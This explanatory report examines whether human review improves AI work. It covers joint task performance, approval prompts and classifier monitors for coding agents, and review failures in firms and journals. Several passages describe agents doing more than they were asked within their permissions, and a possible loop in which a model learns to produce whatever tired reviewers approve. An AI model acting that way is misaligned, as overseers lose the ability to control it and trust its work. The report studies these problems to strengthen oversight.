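On average, adding a person hasn't improved on the AI alone. People with AI tend to do better than people without it, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results vary a great deal, and a person who knows something the AI doesn't can still improve its work.

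### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that people and AI work best together might be comparing the pair with a person alone, with the AI alone, or with the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why this matters. People did several tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. These are the results for two of the tasks:

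| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Change from person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Change from AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Change from the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

In the hotel example, a firm that already had the AI would have caught more fake reviews by leaving the person out, though a company could truthfully advertise the result as a 14-point improvement over people working alone.

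A firm deciding whether to give its staff an AI model should compare their work with and without it, while a firm deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system should compare the system's results with and without the reviewer. The main BCG results compare consultants who had GPT-4 with consultants who didn't, so they don't show whether the consultants improved on what GPT-4 would have written alone.

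### Better models, same grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people do better work as their AI improves. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as evaluating supplier contracts. Merali randomly assigned each person either no AI or one of 13 language models, and experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers from 11 models working alone. People without AI averaged 3.5 on these tasks.

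| | Model alone | People using such a model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | 5–6 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

People working with a weak model produced better work than either did alone. With the strongest models, people still did better than those without AI, but worse than the model alone.

For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the grade it earned working alone rose by about half a point. The grades of people using the models didn't rise, although the margin of error allows for a gain of up to about a quarter of a point.

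Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse, pulling both toward their own level. For example, someone who cut a paragraph that seemed unnecessary and added their own recommendation would probably improve a poor report, but the same edits could remove the best part of a good one.

However, the experiment didn't track drafts from the model to the final version. Participants wrote their own prompts, so many may never have seen the answer that would have earned a 6. Someone who asked only for an outline and then wrote a mediocre report had no good AI draft to make worse. The results show that people got much less out of the strongest models than they could have, but not how much of that shortfall came from bad edits. A self-automator who pasted in the whole task and submitted the reply might well have beaten most of the others.

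The grades for individual models are also rough. Merali had only 109 answers from models working alone, or about ten per model. If the grades for those answers varied as much as the grades for people's work, one model's average could easily be off by a point.

Pay may have mattered too. Participants were paid per task, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and they couldn't see what grade a draft would get. They earned $15 for an acceptable answer and $30 for a grade of 5 or more, so they also had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 6, but that doesn't explain the average of 4.3, which is below the bonus threshold.

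Most participants came from Prolific. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants, and 79% of participants had at least three years of experience, but none of them risked losing a real client. They also used a basic chat interface with limited access to tools, so the results may understate what people can do with a model they use every day.

The biggest limitation for oversight is that participants were producing work, not just reviewing it. A reviewer starts with a finished draft and can leave it unchanged. One of Merali's tasks resembled review, because managers had to correct a junior analyst's report full of wrong figures. But Merali classed it with the tasks that required tools, so the comparison with AI alone doesn't include it.

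### Results from many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.64 would move an average performer to about the 74th percentile.

| People with AI compared with | Difference in standard deviations |
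|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Merali's participants did creation tasks, and the strongest models still did better without them, so whether the person or the AI is better at the task may matter more than the type of task.

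In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain why people improved on the AI at identifying birds but not at spotting fake reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing.

Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scores higher alone is also slightly unfair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and researchers then measure the pair against that higher score. This probably explains a little of the pair's shortfall.

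In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Leaving out experiments with unusual results shrinks that deficit to 0.20. Generative AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern.

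Only 171 of the results, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore can't show whether adding a human reviewer improves on the AI alone, which a firm should find out before it adds one. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the job, which is roughly how centaurs work. But the researchers tested many such factors, so this result could be due to chance, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

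People working with AI did much better in one large study. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed answers from 667 people to questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Talking with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself.

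Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed a different experiment, in which people received the AI's advice but couldn't discuss it, and people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore help people correct an AI, at least on short questions with definite answers. Part of the gain could come from giving the AI more than one attempt. If a follow-up question is enough for GPT-4o to find its mistake, software could send that question without a person.

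### Checking published research

In most of the experiments so far, people did a task themselves. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested people checking other people's work. In 2024 they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further tests.

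Some teams had no AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were asked not to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as teams without AI, but found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's conclusions). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Members of AI-assisted teams later said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and finding files. They may have found fewer major errors because they read less of the original code themselves, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

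The AI-led teams don't show what ChatGPT could do alone, and Brodeur and colleagues call these teams' results a lower bound. The people on these teams couldn't look at the material, which is close to the definition of nominal oversight. The AI-assisted teams used the same models and did far better, so a person who can see the evidence adds much more than one who can only pass messages along.

### Lawyers and advertisements

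Two comparisons from late 2025 seem to show that AI does better without people, but neither tested a person reviewing the AI's work.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with practicing lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products between 74% and 78%.

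The scoring may have favored the AI products, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that sometimes left out parts of the reference answer. Vals AI also has a commercial relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. The study's main gap is that it didn't test lawyers working with AI. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, so a lawyer who knew when to overrule the AI might have beaten both the AI alone and the lawyers alone.

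The advertising study tested a combination, but it had AI edit people's work rather than people edit the AI's. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by human experts. Having AI modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that a model has less freedom when working within an existing picture, and that people found the modified ads less realistic.

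Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, points out that the researchers should also have tested ads that AI made and experts then edited. Such editing could help, because an expert might be able to pick out images that look like AI. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad displays, found that ads with AI-generated images got more clicks only if the images didn't look like AI.

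### When a person adds value

**The person has information the AI lacks.** A lawyer may know that a client wants to settle quickly, which isn't in any statute or court decision. Vals AI found that lawyers had an advantage on questions that needed a deeper understanding of context, and that they could supply missing background without being told to. A reviewer who has only the same documents as the AI doesn't have this advantage.

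**The person makes different mistakes.** If both get the same questions wrong, neither can correct the other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer from three people and compared it with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

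| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

The AI got 653 right and the people 625. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 780.

Combining separate answers can capture some of this gain. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of clinicians and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. But a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw several possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, because those who saw Sonnet's answers did better on the questions it got right. The researchers didn't design this as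 a randomized comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

**The person knows when to defer.** In the table, only one of the two, the person or the AI, was right on 282 questions. The AI was right on 155 of them, or 55%. A person with the final say therefore improves on the AI only by choosing correctly on more than 55% of these questions. Someone who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would get about 639 right in total, fewer than the AI alone.

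Whether adding a person helps can depend on who goes first. Kahn describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT made the best diagnoses when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the order was reversed, the diagnoses were worse than ChatGPT's alone. Seeing the AI's answer first can evidently help a person who knows enough to judge it.

### What stronger models change

When the model is better, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more good work they could make worse, as the review formula in the first section shows. Deferring to the model is also the right choice more often. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a different set of questions. The model got 68.9% right and people got 49.9% right. People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

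These figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions. A person with the final say would have to choose correctly in about three-quarters of their disagreements with the model to match its accuracy. The questions differ from those in Shi and colleagues' study, so the rise from 55% isn't a trend over time, but the required share will rise whenever a model's accuracy advantage over its reviewers grows.

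Both studies chose questions that were hard for AI. Shi and colleagues kept only sets on which their screening models scored below 70%. On routine work that a 2026 model nearly always gets right, a reviewer would have even less room to improve the average.

Published research also lags behind the models. Brodeur and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI-led teams' 37% is weak evidence about current agents. *AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of the progress since then. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the statistics. A separate model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, but warn that these audits don't establish the accuracy of the whole process.

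Private information stays valuable as models get stronger, because a model can't deduce what a client said on the phone. But firms can give an AI agent access to their email and files, and the more documents they add, the less information only the reviewer has.

### Why average quality isn't enough

Merali's grades score a slightly clumsy report and a disastrous one on the same scale, but a firm may care far more about avoiding the disaster. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 memos, two of which contain an error that would cost $50,000, and a reviewer's edits make each memo worth $20 less on average, a total loss of $20,000. A reviewer who catches 30% of such errors saves an average of $30,000, so the review is worth having if it costs less than $10,000. A reviewer who catches 15% saves an average of only $15,000, so the firm would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free.

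Average accuracy can also hide a decline in how well people catch the most important problems. When Shi and colleagues had people judge AI agents' plans, participants without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With the two kinds of AI assistance tested, that figure fell to 81.2% and 84.9%, while participants got better at recognizing safe plans. If most plans are safe, overall accuracy could rise even as people miss more of the unsafe ones.

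A second AI could do some of this checking, and would probably cost less than a person, but it may make the same errors as the first. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. Always choosing correctly between the two models would have given about 75% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing correctly between people and either model. People can therefore catch some errors that a second model would miss, even when they are less accurate overall.

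## Can people supervise AI agents by approving their actions?

In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people who approved an AI agent's actions one at a time stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Approving each action therefore seems to be a poor safeguard. People can supervise an agent in other ways, such as changing its plan or limiting what it can access.

### From one document to hundreds of small decisions

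An analyst can review a finished AI-written brief before it has any effect, but an agent acts while it works. If someone asks it to tidy a folder of sales reports, it might rename files, delete duplicates and email a colleague. Rejecting its final summary wouldn't restore the deleted files or unsend the email. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, therefore distinguishes between checking the code an agent produces and checking the actions it takes along the way.

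The usual way to check actions is a permission prompt. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The agent chooses an action, such as deleting a folder of old test results, and writes the command for it.
3. The software compares the action with the user's permission settings. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
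4. The developer sees the proposed action and can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse.
5. If the developer agrees, the command runs and the agent uses the result to choose its next action. If the developer refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

The agent cannot act until the person agrees, but the person often has little information on which to base the decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show only the command, on a single line. A developer can see that the agent is asking to delete a folder, but not whether the folder holds the only copy of something. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

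*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

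### What Anthropic measured

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, replacing manual approval. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with two separate sets of figures, one from ordinary use and one from a paid trial.

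| Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Users approved 97% of permission prompts | Ordinary use |
| Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed | Ordinary use |
| 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off | Ordinary use |
| People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Trial |
| Auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands | Trial |

The 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users reviewed the commands, because most commands were probably safe. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a rate of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

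The trial is more informative because the researchers knew which command was bad. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

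Anthropic calls these commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't define the term or list the commands. If the researchers chose commands that fit the classifier's criteria, the trial favored the classifier. Less obvious dangers would probably have been harder for both people and the classifier to catch.

Anthropic's totals also show how often people and auto mode made the same mistake:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
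|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If people and auto mode had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 937, or 89.0%. People caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they added almost nothing as a backup.

The trial results don't include how many safe commands auto mode blocked, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. One hint comes from Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Needless blocks therefore affected at most about a tenth of its sessions.

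Developers at work might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, since the testers had none of their own code to lose and may have realized that nothing in a test could do real damage. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers to match auto mode.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But people who click through quickly see more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

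Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company has also argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action. But its staff seem to trust the product, since they told the developer Willison (2026) that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but an independent trial with different commands would be much stronger evidence.

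Anthropic's data from real work is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

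Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do their own job while judging actions that arrive faster than they can follow, so they start to approve out of habit. Over time, because the agent does the work, they also lose the skills they need to recognize a bad action. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

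The evidence for the first part is fairly good. Besides Anthropic's trial, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite another finding from the study, that developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Most of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so these habits may not be typical.

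The claim about lasting damage has weaker support. Interviews at one point in time can't show that anyone got worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which found a decline, but the later Norwegian trial did not. They also cite research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well people find mistakes. A direct test would measure how many of an agent's errors the same people catch before and after months of working with agents.

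Mitchell and colleagues call the training problem a "potential" feedback loop, and they don't cite a case of an agent that learned to exploit tired reviewers. The loop is plausible, because people often prefer agreeable models to accurate ones. Developers could reduce the risk by checking whether approved actions were right before training on the approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent asks people to authorize actions in the middle of a plan, whereas a search engine gives them pages to judge. So far, some users have adapted by having agents ask for approval less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

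*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may still be overseeing the agent, but by stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving every step. That can work only if they are watching closely enough to notice problems.

### Fewer prompts and limits set in advance

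If people approve badly because they see too many prompts, the obvious remedy is to show them fewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this by saving approval for decisions that need human judgment, and by letting the agent finish a unit of work so that a person can review the related changes together.

People could also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can judge it without decoding a command. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found an error. Even if they approve a good plan, the agent may carry it out badly.

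Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone paying attention when the agent acts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where, by default, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need permission to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a computing job. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, is stricter. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability.

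Limits are useful only if they are tight enough. Nearly all Claude Code users with standing rules had at least one that, in practice, allowed almost any command. Rules that broad have no effect in auto mode.

Even tight limits don't ensure that an agent does only what the user wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. For example, an agent with permission to edit a project folder might rewrite ten files when the user wanted one small fix. No approval prompt would appear, so the user would find out only by reviewing the finished work.

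Unclear instructions also cause problems for automated checks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when requests were deliberately ambiguous. The user has an advantage in such cases because only they know what they meant.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people in one trial missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. People might do much better with a few prompts a week that they know are important, but the trial didn't test this.

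### One person, many agents

Approving each action becomes even less practical when one person runs several agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Someone who did nothing but watch would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work, and someone who spent a fifth of the week watching would have two minutes. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

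As a result, the agents spend about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does no harm, but a queue of them gives people a reason to approve actions quickly. Meetings are also making people's attention scarcer. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in them than a year earlier, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

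Employees have responded by monitoring their agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share rose from 10% to 22%, according to the Korean summary. The figure describes how Anthropic uses its agents, so it doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their week supervising. Some of this work involves using agents to help track other agents, which saves attention but puts another AI system between the person and the work.

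Supervising many agents is more like management. The person decides what each agent should do and what it can touch, checks some of the results closely, and steps in when there is a problem. Anthropic's economic research found that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. By the two questions in the BCG study, these users are cyborgs rather than self-automators, even if they never read the result.

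A manager also has to choose which actions to check. Suppose ten agents take 100 actions each, and 20 of the 1,000 actions delete something, send something or spend money. A manager who checks 50 actions at random will see, on average, one of those 20. If the agents are instead set to stop before every such action, the manager will see all 20 and, in the same total time, can spend more than twice as long on each.

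Looking less closely at the rest may be reasonable if the agents do good work. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't include mistakes nobody has found yet, and people who have stopped reading most of the code will find fewer mistakes.

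## How does human review work in companies that have deployed AI?

Most organizations let at least some AI output through without review. When a firm requires a check, people don't always do it, and outsiders have found errors that more than one layer of reviewers missed. Firms rarely publish how well their review works, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and failures that became public.

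### What companies and workers report

In a survey published in March 2025, McKinsey asked organizations how much of their generative AI output people review before use. According to a summary by AI Native Landscape, 27% reviewed all of it, and a similar share reviewed 20% or less. Professional services firms, which can lose clients or face lawsuits over a mistake, tended to review everything.

Those shares may be out of date. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at large companies were using AI agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier, so there is probably more output to review. Among the 2026 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44% were top executives and only 13% had no management role. If the 2025 respondents were similar, the review figures mostly describe what senior people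 believe happens in their organizations.

Workers' own answers are less reassuring. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, finishing in January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. Someone who did this only once, for the subject line of an email, could also say yes, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of employees never check.

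A more recent figure is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether it covers all respondents or only those who use AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 US workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. But in Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*, which presents the same survey, 59% of respondents had not used AI at work. If the 35% is a share of all respondents, it could amount to nearly nine in ten AI users rather than about one in three.

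When people skip checks, it doesn't seem to be because they think AI is reliable. In a 2026 survey reported by HR Dive, only 17% of US adults called workplace AI reliable without human oversight, and another 35% called it reliable with a light review.

Some AI output also reaches managers unlabeled. In a survey of 2,037 US workers described in Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025. Companies that require human review of all AI output can't enforce that rule when only the employee who submitted the work knows that AI produced it.

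Surveys like these can show that people often use AI output without reviewing it. If anything, they understate how often, since people have more reason to hide a skipped check than to invent one. They can't measure the quality of the checks, because a manager who only fixes the tone of every report could truthfully claim to review everything.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that helps apply penalties to people on welfare. Deloitte's report, dated July 4, 2025, cited academic works that don't exist.

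In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) explained how this happened. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code. After the review was finished, Deloitte's team also used AI for two small publishing jobs, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, the team gave the AI its source list, the draft citations and instructions to follow a style guide.

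By the BCG study's definitions, the team was working as a centaur when it did the research and then handed AI the formatting of its citations. Keeping control of the analysis doesn't prevent errors from entering when AI polishes the result, even though this seems like one of the safest ways to use it. A model asked to complete a citation with a missing detail may supply one that looks right but is wrong.

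Deloitte's staff were supposed to catch such errors. They had been trained to review all output against source materials and had the source list, although the letter doesn't give how long they spent reviewing. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with this training and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff followed the process, it wasn't good enough to catch a nonexistent book. Otherwise, the process may have been fine, but nobody made sure staff used it.

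The errors came to light because Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, read the report. Accounting Times reports that he found over a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* show that a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, and Deloitte then investigated. They also show that the journalist reported more errors five days after the first enquiry, this time in citations of court cases.

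Deloitte's follow-up review found further mistakes, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report in October. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Australian Greens party's account of evidence to the Senate. The government maintained that the corrections didn't affect Deloitte's recommendations, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*.

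### Court filings that cite invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 decisions by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

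Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Those people usually had no colleague to review their work, so their cases show little about review in firms. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 885 US entries from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Courts identified the lawyers' AI tool in 117 entries. ChatGPT was the most common, but 30 to 40 entries involved a product sold to lawyers, so output from specialist tools also needs checking.

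In April 2026 the problem came up at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms. Its emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings contained invented citations, and quotations that don't appear in the cases cited.

*Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the law firm's office manual required lawyers to check all AI-generated citations before anything went to a court, and that the firm instructed them in training to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible, told the judge that people hadn't followed the AI policy and that the citation review hadn't caught the errors.

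Any reviewer could have looked up the cited cases, because court decisions are public. The published accounts don't include how much time the reviewers had, though people usually prepare emergency motions in a hurry. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, and Dietderich learned of them a week after the filing.

Dietderich's letter listed roughly 40 corrections, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* notes that some of them fixed clerical errors that had nothing to do with AI. The review missed those errors too, which suggests that reviewers weren't checking the citations closely, rather than that the AI's made-up material was too convincing to spot.

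Lat reports in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller's own filings had contained AI errors the year before. Its lawyers may be no more careful than Sullivan & Cromwell's, but a lawyer has a much stronger reason to look for mistakes in an opponent's brief than in a colleague's.

Time pressure is easier to see in a Delaware case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, which the court itself had discovered. The judge fined two of them but not the local counsel, who had taken responsibility for the brief despite receiving it at the last minute.

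### Invented references in medical papers

Medical journals have more layers of review than most companies. Authors are responsible for their references, outside experts read the manuscript, and editors handle it before publication. In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues measured how many fake references get past all three layers.

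An AI-assisted audit checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that the audit found 4,046 references to works that don't exist, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

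The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, notes that not all of the fake references came from AI, but Topaz considers the link to AI very likely. The audit looked only for works that don't exist, so it would have missed a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

Reviewers and editors could have looked up any entry in the reference lists online, but nobody recorded how much time they spent on references. Bove reports that most affected papers had only one or two fakes among several dozen references. If one reference in a list of 40 is fake, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Since 276 papers in 277 had no fake references, even a reviewer who looked up every entry would nearly always find nothing, which makes it hard to keep checking.

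Publishers didn't correct many of the papers after publication either. When Topaz's team did the audit, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%.

### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, a large US health insurer, had doctors approve a computer's decisions long before generative AI. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its system, PXDX. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

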